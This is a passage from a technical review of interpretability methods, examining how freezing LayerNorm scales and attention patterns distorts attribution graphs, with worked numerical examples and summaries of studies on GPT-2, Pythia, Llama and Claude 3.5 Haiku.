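Suppose the output is the first coordinate of the vector (3, 4) divided by the vector's length, which is 5. If the length is frozen at 5, the first coordinate contributes 3/5 = 0.6 and the second contributes nothing. The true derivatives of the output are 16/125 = 0.128 with respect to the first coordinate and −12/125 = −0.096 with respect to the second. Multiplying them by the coordinates gives gradient attributions of 0.384 and −0.384. These sum to zero, as they must for any output that stays the same when the whole vector is rescaled.

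| | First component (3) | Second component (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attribution | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Real change if the component grows by 1% | +0.0038 | −0.0038 |
| Real change if the component is removed | −0.6 | +0.4 |

For a 1% change, the gradient gives the correct effect for both components. The frozen calculation predicts +0.006 for the first and no change for the second.

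The comparison is less clear-cut when a whole component is removed. Without the first component, the vector is (0, 4) and the output falls to 0, exactly as the frozen attribution predicts. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.384. Without the second component, the vector is (3, 0) and the output rises by 0.4 to 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.384, while the frozen attribution predicts no change.

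The frozen attribution is correct for the first component only because nothing else contributes to the first coordinate. Removing the component leaves a zero there, and zero divided by any length is zero. In a real model, many components usually contribute to a reading, so the effect of removing one depends on the new length.

### How large the error is in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the last normalization and recorded how much the correct token's logit changed. They compared this true direct effect with the usual estimate, which keeps the original scale. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average difference between the two was 49% of the average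 size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

The same measurement on a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm gave an error of 0%. The error must be zero there, because with a constant divisor the estimate and the true effect are the same formula. A third model, fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm left in, had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't remove the error.

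The 49% figure applies to whole heads and to the last normalization step, while an attribution graph contains a frozen scale before every attention block and MLP. Baroni and colleagues also looked only at the correct token's logit. A change of scale multiplies all logits by the same factor, so part of the error could be a shift that every token shares, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The error in the difference between two logits might therefore be smaller. Still, the error from freezing the scale is clearly not negligible for someone who wants to know what removing a head would do.

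### Models without LayerNorm

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, was the first to remove LayerNorm from a trained GPT-2 Small, replacing each scale with a constant averaged over several prompts. Heimersheim replaced the scales one at a time, with some further training after each step so that the model could adjust, because replacing them all at once damaged the model beyond recovery.

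Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed normalization first before the MLPs, then before the attention heads, and finally before the unembedding. They also added a training penalty that pushed the scale toward the same value at every position. The table compares the resulting models with the best version that kept LayerNorm. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the real next token, measured on a filtered sample of the Pile, a large text collection.

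| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

More fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small lasting benefit. It may also protect the model from unfamiliar input. On the unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. Three samples out of 10,000 caused this. They contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens after these characters reached the millions. Normalization limits the length of the vector that the unembedding receives, and therefore the size of the logits. Without that limit, the logits probably grew very large.

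Heimersheim takes the success of the LayerNorm-free model as evidence that linearizing LayerNorm "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". However, a model that learns to work without a mechanism may well have used it before. The experiment shows that language modeling doesn't require scales that vary with the input, but an attribution graph is supposed to describe the original model, which has them.

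The collapse of the untrained model isn't evidence against attribution graphs either. Heimersheim used average scales, so the vectors passed on at each step were slightly wrong from the start and the errors accumulated. A graph avoids this problem by using the exact scale from each position in the prompt.

Attribution patching multiplies the difference between two prompts' activations by a derivative to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into the other. It performs badly on the residual stream, and researchers had blamed LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues also used LayerNorm-free models to test this explanation, on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The estimates were no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free model than in the fine-tuned control. Attribution patching already uses the full derivative of normalization,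 so its errors come from the network's curvature between the two prompts. The result suggests that most of this curvature lies in the attention patterns and MLPs. It provides little evidence about the error in slope caused by freezing the scale.

### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons, known as confidence neurons or entropy neurons, affect the output almost entirely by changing the length of the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. They are in the last MLP and have large output weights, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so their output adds little to any particular logit. It does make the residual stream longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

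When a confidence neuron lengthens the residual stream, the order of the tokens stays the same, but the top token becomes less probable. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first has a logit 3 higher than the second, which gives it a probability of 95.3%. If the neuron makes the residual stream 10% longer, the gap shrinks to about 2.73 and the probability falls to 93.9%.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for such neurons by computing how much of each neuron's output lies in the directions that the unembedding suppresses most. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest share also had the largest effects through LayerNorm. The researchers found a similar group in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism isn't limited to GPT-2 or to LayerNorm.

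Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation directly by removing the normalization. They identified the same three top confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the version without LayerNorm, then replaced each neuron's activation with its average. In the original model, replacing all three activations lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by more than 3%. The loss changed by only about 0.1%. In the LayerNorm-free model, neither changed. The neurons still had the same large weights, but they could no longer influence the output.

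The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium's predictions were also more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. The lost neurons don't explain all of the damage. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free version, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, entropy barely differed between the original and LayerNorm-free models (2.40 and 2.38).

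Confidence neurons in real models behave like the second component in the two-component example, which had a considerable effect but a frozen attribution of zero. A transcoder feature that reproduced a confidence neuron's output would have almost no edge to any logit, so pruning would probably delete it. The graph could still explain why the model gave one token a higher probability than another, but not why that probability was 94% instead of 95%, if such a feature caused the difference.

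### Self-repair after an ablation

The scale also complicates the experiments researchers use to check their explanations. When they ablate a component, the output often changes less than the component's direct effect would suggest. Researchers first attributed this effect, called self-repair, to later heads and MLPs that compensate for the loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that normalization produces some self-repair without help from later components. The clearest evidence came from the Pythia models, which run each layer's attention block and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer. These heads still showed self-repair.

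For such a head, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where *S* and *S′* are the scales before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. The formula is exact for changes of any size. In the two-component example, removing the second component changes the scale from 5 to 3 and has no direct effect, so the output rises by (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.4, as it should.

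A small change of scale can hide a substantial direct effect because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the head makes the scale 2% smaller, so that *S*/*S′* is about 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the lost contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.3 = 0.306, so the logit falls by 0.006. An experimenter would conclude that the head does nothing, although its edge in a graph would be 0.3. The probabilities depend on the gaps between token logits, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a 2% change adds 0.2 to a gap of 10.

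Ablation usually shortens the residual stream because components tend to point in similar directions, especially when several of them favor the same token. Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the normalization scale on 91% of these tokens, compared with 99% when they replaced it with its average and 100% when they set it to zero. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

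Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, which they describe as a rough indication. The calculation divides the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. It covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects and caps each token's percentage between 0 and 100, because the uncapped values were too extreme to average. They note that the same figure could partly mean that normalization repaired more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

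Later studies attributed smaller shares of the repair to normalization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads in GPT-2 XL that copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and measured what contributed to the resulting repair. After they removed the ten strongest heads, the model recovered 0.97 logits of what it had lost. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. The final normalization supplied the remaining 0.14 or so, about one seventh. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits however many heads they removed, and it became slightly negative beyond about 140 heads. These figures isolate only the effect of the final normalization scale. Any effect of the earlier scales is included in the 0.51 and the 0.32, because they change what the later heads and MLPs receive.

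*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a test that froze the scales during the ablation. Heads already known to act as backups kept 81% of their increase in activity, so about a fifth of the increase depended on normalization. The known backups also became easier to tell apart from other heads. A score for this, which is 1 when every backup ranks above every other head, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Freezing is useful here as an experimental control because it separates a rescaling that affects everything from a response by particular heads.

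In newer models, the type of intervention matters a great deal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B judge whether a statement is true. In each model, they found the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict and replaced their activations with those from the opposite kind of statement. The final normalization scale changed by less than 3% in five of the six combinations of model and statement type, and by about 8% in the sixth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the compensating neurons they examined, and it worked in the wrong direction in half of the cases they tabulated.

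This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda. A swap replaces one vector with another of similar or greater length, so there is no reason to expect it to shorten the residual stream as a deletion can. Ahmad and colleagues make this point and add that deletion experiments still need to control for scale. When testing a graph, swapping in a natural value therefore disturbs the scale less than setting a feature to zero. None of these studies used a model released after 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a frontier model.

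### Why the scale grows with depth

The normalization scale also changes systematically from layer to layer. In most current transformers, each block normalizes only its own copy of the residual stream, so nothing shortens the stream as layers add to it. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, adding to a vector makes it longer unless the added part points against it. In its experiments, residual streams in standard models became up to 120 times as long as those in an alternative design that prevents the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known and reports that standard models learn normalization constants that vary with depth.

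In a simple model where all the outputs added to the residual stream have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the stream's length grows with the square root of their number. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this assumption to justify dividing the stream by that square root, which keeps its size roughly constant. After 4 outputs of length 1, the undivided stream has length 2, and after 64 it has length 8. If a feature wrote one of these vectors at the start, its vector is half as long as the stream at the first point and an eighth as long at the second. After normalization, the feature's edge to a target at the second point is therefore a quarter of its edge to a target at the first point that reads it in the same way.

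The graph shows both edges correctly because it uses the recorded scale at each layer. But the 60 outputs in between caused the weakening, and no edge represents that effect. Removing one of 64 such outputs shortens the stream by about 0.8%, which would add 0.08 to a logit gap of 10. The missing term is therefore likely to be small for most individual components in a deep model but large for all of them together.

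Exceptions occur where a few components account for much of the residual stream's length. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length at the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer and stays far greater than at other positions. In the LayerNorm-free version, it remained between about 300 and 500. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies the extremely large values that some entries of the residual stream take. It describes the stream's size as having little effect on the forward pass, because the next block normalizes it, but a significant effect on derivatives. Edge weights are computed from derivatives, so a component that produces one of these values reduces the weights of all edges that leave the same position through a later normalization step. The graph includes the reduced weights but does not show that this component reduced them.

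### When a frozen scale is good enough

The main defense of freezing the scales is that all the inputs a target receives at its own position are divided by the same number. If that number were 10% larger, every edge into the target would be about 9% smaller, but the edges would keep their signs and their order of size. When Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much one node influences another, they rescale the absolute values of the edges into each node to sum to one, which cancels the target's own divisor.

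Normalization scales also tend to vary little between inputs, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, according to earlier work that Heimersheim cites.

An attribution graph with fixed normalization scales is enough to show which earlier features supplied the parts of a given vector that a later feature responded to. The ranking of those earlier features doesn't depend on how the scale got its value. The graph is also enough to explain why one output token got a higher logit than another, because the final scale multiplies every logit by the same factor and can't change their order.

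The defense has limits. Information that arrives through an attention head was also normalized at its source position, so edges from different positions contain different divisors in addition to the shared one. Edges into different targets don't share a divisor. Features also have fixed activation thresholds. If a feature's threshold is 1 and its preactivation is 1.05, a 10% longer residual stream would increase the divisor enough to switch the feature off and remove it from the graph, even though the order of its incoming edges would be the same.

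The defense fails for predictions about interventions because it covers a change in the shared scale but not the differences in how much each component changes that scale. Suppose that a feature has an edge of +0.05 to the gap between two logits, the gap is 10, and the feature makes the residual stream 1% longer. The extra length shrinks the gap by about 1% of 10, or 0.1, which is twice what the edge adds. Strengthening the feature slightly would therefore reduce the gap, although the graph shows a positive effect. The graph's ranking is also wrong, because it places this feature above one that has a smaller positive edge but no effect on the length, and strengthening that one would increase the gap.

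A researcher can check for this using only values from the original run. The missing term for a direct effect, $-y\,(\hat{x} \cdot w)/|x|$, depends only on the target's reading, the residual stream and the vector that the component added to it. Where the term is much smaller than the edge, freezing that scale made little difference to the direct effect of a small change. If the component is removed completely, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives the exact effect at the final normalization, and the same algebra applies to any single normalization step.

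## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed?

Some features matter only because they change where a head attends. When attention patterns are held fixed, an attribution graph has no edge for that effect, however large it is. Holding a normalization scale fixed also distorts the effects of features, but it preserves the ranking of a target's inputs from its own position, because they are all divided by the same number.

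### The missing term

Take one attention head at one position. It has a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ that it can attend to, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $A_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Let $v_j$ be the value at position $j$, meaning the vector that the head's OV circuit would copy from there. The head's output is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$. A small upstream change can alter both the values and the weights:

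$$\Delta o \approx \sum_j A_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j.$$

Freezing the attention pattern sets every $\Delta A_j$ to zero, which removes the sum with $\Delta A_j$. The graph keeps the sum with $\Delta v_j$, which covers changes in what the head copies.

The derivative of the softmax shows what that sum contains. Raising one score increases its own weight and takes weight from all the others, so

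$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = A_j(\delta_{jk} - A_k), \qquad \Delta A_j \approx A_j\left(\Delta s_j - \overline{\Delta s}\right).$$

Here $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\overline{\Delta s} = \sum_k A_k\,\Delta s_k$ is the average change in score, weighted by attention. Substituting this into the deleted sum gives

$$\sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j \approx \sum_j A_j\left(\Delta s_j - \overline{\Delta s}\right)v_j = \text{Cov}_A(\Delta s, v).$$

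The missing term is therefore the covariance between the score changes and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is large when the scores rise more at positions with one kind of content than at positions with another.

The covariance is zero if the change adds the same amount to every score. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) derives this condition for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to alter its behavior. A vector added to the queries changes attention only if it shifts the scores by different amounts at different positions. The covariance is also zero if all the attended positions have the same value, because the head's output is then the same however it distributes its attention. Freezing a quantity causes no first-order error if the change doesn't move that quantity or the output doesn't depend on it, as with the clamped substance in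 metabolic control analysis.

Features can influence the scores from either end. Leaving out normalization and a constant factor, the score is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending and $x_j$ is the residual stream at the position it might attend to. A feature on the query side adds a vector to $x_i$ and can change every score at once, by amounts that depend on what the other positions contain. A feature on the key side adds a vector to one $x_j$ and changes only that position's score. In that case the missing term simplifies to

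$$A_j\,\Delta s_j\,(v_j - o),$$

which is the attention to the position, times the change in its score, times the difference between its value and what the head already outputs.

A key-side feature can have the opposite effect to the one its edge indicates. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 1 and 0, so the head outputs 0.75. A feature at the first position supplies 0.2 of the value there, so its edge is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The feature also lowers that position's attention score by 1. Making the feature 1% stronger adds 0.0015 to the output through the value but subtracts 0.75 × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0019 through the attention pattern, so the output falls even though the edge is positive.

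### Features that only direct attention

A query-side feature may have no edge through the head. For example, with the same two positions, values and weights, suppose a feature at the attending position adds 2 to the first score. The head copies nothing from this feature, so its effect is exactly 0 when the pattern is frozen.

The gradient through the softmax gives a much better estimate. With two positions, the slope of the output with respect to the gap between the scores is $A(1 - A)$, here 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the estimated effect of a contribution of 2 to the gap is 0.375. Removing the feature lowers the gap from 1.10 to −0.90 and the attention to the first position from 0.75 to 0.29, so the output falls by 0.46. The gradient underestimates this by about a fifth because the slope gets steeper than 0.1875 as the gap shrinks, reaching its maximum of 0.25 where the two weights are equal.

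The gradient fails when attention is already concentrated on one position. Suppose two features each add 5 to the gap between two positions' attention scores, and nothing else contributes to it. The gap is then 10, and the head attends to the first position with a weight of 0.99995. Removing one feature reduces the gap to 5 and the weight to 0.993, so the output falls by only 0.007. Removing both reduces the gap to 0 and the weight to 0.5.

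| What is removed | Loss predicted with the pattern frozen | Loss predicted by the gradient | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one feature that adds 2 to the gap | 0 | 0.375 | 0.46 |
| One of two features that each add 5 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| Both features that each add 5 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

In the case with two features, unfreezing the attention pattern hardly helps. When one position gets nearly all the attention, the slope of the softmax is close to zero, so the frozen calculation is almost right for small changes. A control coefficient also describes small changes, so it would be close to zero for both features, even though together they account for where the head attends. Removing one feature at a time would not reveal their effect either. A researcher would have to remove both, or compare the prompt with another on which the head attends to a different position.

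### Graphs that leave out the deciding step

Ameisen and colleagues published examples of this failure alongside their method. They say they concentrated on case studies in which attention wasn't the crux of the computation, and that on many other prompts the limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". The published successes are therefore a poor guide to how often a graph built with frozen attention explains an output.

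The simplest failure involves induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output logit. The graph correctly shows that the model copied the name, but not why heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally".

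In the standard account of induction, one head first moves information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". A later head, the induction head, then attends to a position whose preceding word matches the current one. The induction head uses the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" in its keys, which help determine where it attends. It doesn't need to copy that information to its output, so the graph has no edge for the information's main effect. Earlier methods had explained induction in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a regression in this case. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later decomposed the attention scores and found that features for the names of aunts and uncles were among their causes.

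The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out more. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens following "(B)", to the letter B itself and to features that promote saying "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is presumably what anyone would want to learn from it.

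Ameisen and colleagues manually identified three features that seem to fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspected that heads at the end of the prompt use the features to find the right option and then copy its letter, and the later decomposition of scores supported a mechanism of this kind. With frozen attention, however, the graph would probably look much the same if the model had chosen "A" by mistake. Features on the tokens around (A) would feed features that promote "A", and the graph would not show whether the model knew the answer, guessed, or preferred the first option.

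The graph for the acronym "DAG" has a milder version of the problem. It doesn't show why the model started from "Digital" instead of going back to "National", which probably depends on attention. But it shows where each letter came from, so it still explains most of what happened.

### A circuit that works through queries

In these examples, the researchers had to guess at the missing mechanism or find it later. For one older task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already worked it out by experiment. *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

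Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name mover heads, write the answer. From the last token, they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by calculating what the heads would write if they attended entirely to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the heads promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

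If name movers copy any name, something else must stop them from copying "John". Wang and colleagues looked for it with path patching, which reruns the model on the original sentence but, along chosen paths, replaces one component's output with its output on a different sentence. They patched only the paths into the name movers' queries, using replacement sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out because patching any of them considerably reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

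These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. They attend from the last token to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. Part of the signal identifies the repeated name, but the more important part identifies where that name first appeared. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases this positional part as "don't attend to the name in the first position", or in the second, depending on where John was. The signal enters the name movers' queries and shifts their attention to the other name.

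In an attribution graph of this circuit with frozen attention, features on "Mary" would have strong edges to the "Mary" logit, because the name movers' recorded patterns give "Mary" a large weight. Features on the first "John" would have weaker edges to the "John" logit. Features on the second "John" could have edges to features at the last token, since the S-inhibition heads carry information between those positions through their OV circuits. But this signal mainly affects the name movers' queries, so a feature representing it would have no edge to the output for that effect. Pruning would then probably remove the feature and the path leading to it.

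The pruned graph would in effect attribute the answer "Mary" to Mary's appearance in the sentence. This doesn't explain why the model chose Mary over John, who appears twice. The local replacement model would also make a wrong prediction if a researcher changed the features on the second name from "John" to "Mary", as in a sentence where Mary gives the drink and the answer should be "John". With their patterns frozen, the name movers would still attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, whereas the original model would normally redirect them to "John".

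A different method gives independent evidence that the circuit runs through attention scores. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used a standard decomposition of each head's QK matrix to split each attention score into 64 parts, and kept the few that accounted for most of the score. They then identified which earlier heads had written into those parts. For one of the name movers, the main contributors included three of the four S-inhibition heads.

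Franco and Crovella also edited the signals they had found. A typical edit affected fewer than 20 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and usually changed the stream's length by less than 1%. Removing a signal nearly always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better. Since the length barely changed, rescaling by normalization is unlikely to explain these effects. A very small change to the residual stream can therefore still affect a head that selects between two names.

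### How much depends on patterns that can change

The most direct way to measure the loss is to make the same intervention twice, once with later attention patterns allowed to change and once with them frozen. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) define the part of an effect that runs through the attention weights as the part that disappears when every later pattern is frozen. In recent experiments, that part has ranged from almost nothing to the entire effect.

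*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest losses. It studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times in a row. The researchers froze each model's weights and trained a small linear layer to modify the internal state between loops, so that the next loop would perform a different step of the task. One group of small models had to follow links in a graph. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, read sentences in which people pass a letter along a chain and had to say who held it after eight transfers.

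Wu and colleagues then exchanged attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input, while each run kept its own values.

| Run | Attention patterns | Correct, graph models | Correct, Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Its own | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Unsteered | From the steered run | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Steered | Its own | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |
| Steered | From the unsteered run | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |

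The last row corresponds to a local replacement model, where the intervention is applied but the attention patterns stay fixed. Holding the patterns fixed removed about half of the improvement from steering in the graph models. In Ouro it removed all of the improvement, although the patterns of only sixteen selected heads in the last of four loops were replaced. Transferring only the patterns was also nearly enough to produce the improvement in Ouro, while transferring only the values gave no correct answers. An attribution graph of the unsteered run would therefore not have helped predict the effect of steering.

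The size of these losses may partly reflect how the researchers made the intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined a method that trains a direction in a model's internal state so that copying the state along this direction from one prompt's run into another's changes the answer. When training rewarded larger effects, the learned direction often changed the output more than copying the entire state did, and most of the extra effect came through attention. A trained intervention can therefore redirect attention more than the natural differences between two prompts do. Wu and colleagues also trained their steering layer, so their results show that attention patterns can control the computation, but not that the model relies on them as much when processing ordinary inputs.

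Changes in ordinary text can also affect a model's answer mainly through attention patterns. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions with either a neutral sentence or a misleading passage before the options. They kept the questions on which the passage made a model switch from the right answer to a particular wrong one. In Llama-3 8B, one head in layer 17 had the greatest influence on the switch. Restoring its full output from the neutral run raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47.3 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern, while keeping the values from the misled run, raised it by 42.1 points, or 89% as much.

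The layer-17 head copies whichever option it attends to, and the misleading passage mostly changes its attention. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the passage and alter a single direction in the residual stream at the option tokens, which the layer-17 head reads through its keys. Sun and colleagues also tested this connection by altering the outputs of the earlier layers while holding the deciding heads' attention patterns at their previous values. Holding the patterns fixed suppressed the changes in the model's answers. An attribution graph of the misled run with attention held fixed would link the wrong option to the wrong letter, but it would have no edge for the passage's effect on the layer-17 head's attention.

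Both studies looked for heads that matter, and Sun and colleagues also selected prompts on which the answer changed. Their percentages therefore don't measure how much a typical output depends on attention patterns.

A head's values sometimes carry more of the effect than its attention pattern. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares patching only a head's pattern with patching only what it writes through its OV circuit, using prompts with four different layouts. In the "front" layout, patching the pattern scored 0.35 on a measure of how well the patch recovered the original effect, and patching the OV output scored 0.88. Patching the OV output also did better in the examples from two other layouts, while both patches had substantial effects in the fourth. The two scores for the front layout add to more than 1, so they aren't shares of a total. The head multiplies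 attention weights by values, so neither patch isolates a separate portion of its output.

Freezing attention patterns sometimes loses almost nothing. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make models better at mathematics. One of these vectors is normally added to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Math-7B just before the last layer. Adding it only to the input of a single head's value calculation gave the same accuracy. Adding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect.

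The attention pattern didn't matter because the researchers add the same vector at every position, so each position's value changes by the same amount. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head's output also changes by that amount, whatever the pattern. The graph's formula is correct in this case. Sinii and colleagues confirmed that attention wasn't necessary by training a new vector to add after the attention block, and it worked equally well.

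The result was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, where about 70% of the improvement remained when the vector skipped the last attention block. Skipping the block removes the vector's effect on the values as well as on the patterns, so the other 30% or so may not all be due to patterns. In both models, the vector had only one layer left to pass through. A vector added earlier can influence many more patterns, so these results don't show that freezing them is harmless for steering in general.

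Keeping attention unchanged can also remove part of the intended effect of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* introduces a method that removes the component of a steering vector that would redirect attention away from important tokens. Removing more of this component made the vector less effective at improving a model's truthfulness, but the model did better on general tests of reasoning and mathematics. The changes in attention had apparently caused some of the gain in truthfulness and some of the loss in general performance.

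Besides hiding effects, freezing attention patterns can make an intervention look more powerful than it is in the original model, where other heads can respond. To disrupt induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the attention scores of roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it instead.

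## Can the missing attention mechanisms be put back into the graph?

Researchers can now explain many individual attention scores, but they haven't yet turned those explanations into edges that can be summed with the graph's other edges. The main method is QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025. It splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it might attend to.

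### Splitting a score into pairs

The softmax makes an attention pattern hard to decompose, but the scores that go into the softmax are simpler. Each score is bilinear in two residual stream vectors, meaning that it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. If we use a dictionary to write both vectors as sums of features, we can expand the score into a sum with one term for each pair of features.

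Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. For the query position *q* and the key position *k*, these give

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i + b + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j u_j + b + r_k.$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_j$ are feature activations, the *u*'s are the features' vectors, *b* is the autoencoder's constant bias, and $r_q$ and $r_k$ are reconstruction errors. The score is then

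$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\,(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. These terms, plus the bias and error terms, add up to the score. A researcher can sort the feature-pair terms by size to see which pairs made the score high.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong interactions behind the attention to "Sue". One pairs "Mary" features with "token after 'Mary'" features, and the other pairs "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow that pattern.

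| Query side, at the last "Mary" | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" | Key: bias and error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Bias and error | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The entry of 2.4 could be the product of activations of 4 and 3 and a weight of 0.2 between the two features. Deleting the "Mary" feature from the query would lower the score by 2.7, and deleting "token after 'Mary'" from the key would lower it by 2.8. Deleting both would lower it by only 3.1, because the two deletions remove the same 2.4. QK attribution assigns the 2.4 to the pair, so it doesn't have to divide the product between the two features.

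"Mary" barely interacts with "name of aunt or uncle", which shows that the head checks the two conditions independently. Real heads have many more interactions than this. In the same example, the query-side bias interacts with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

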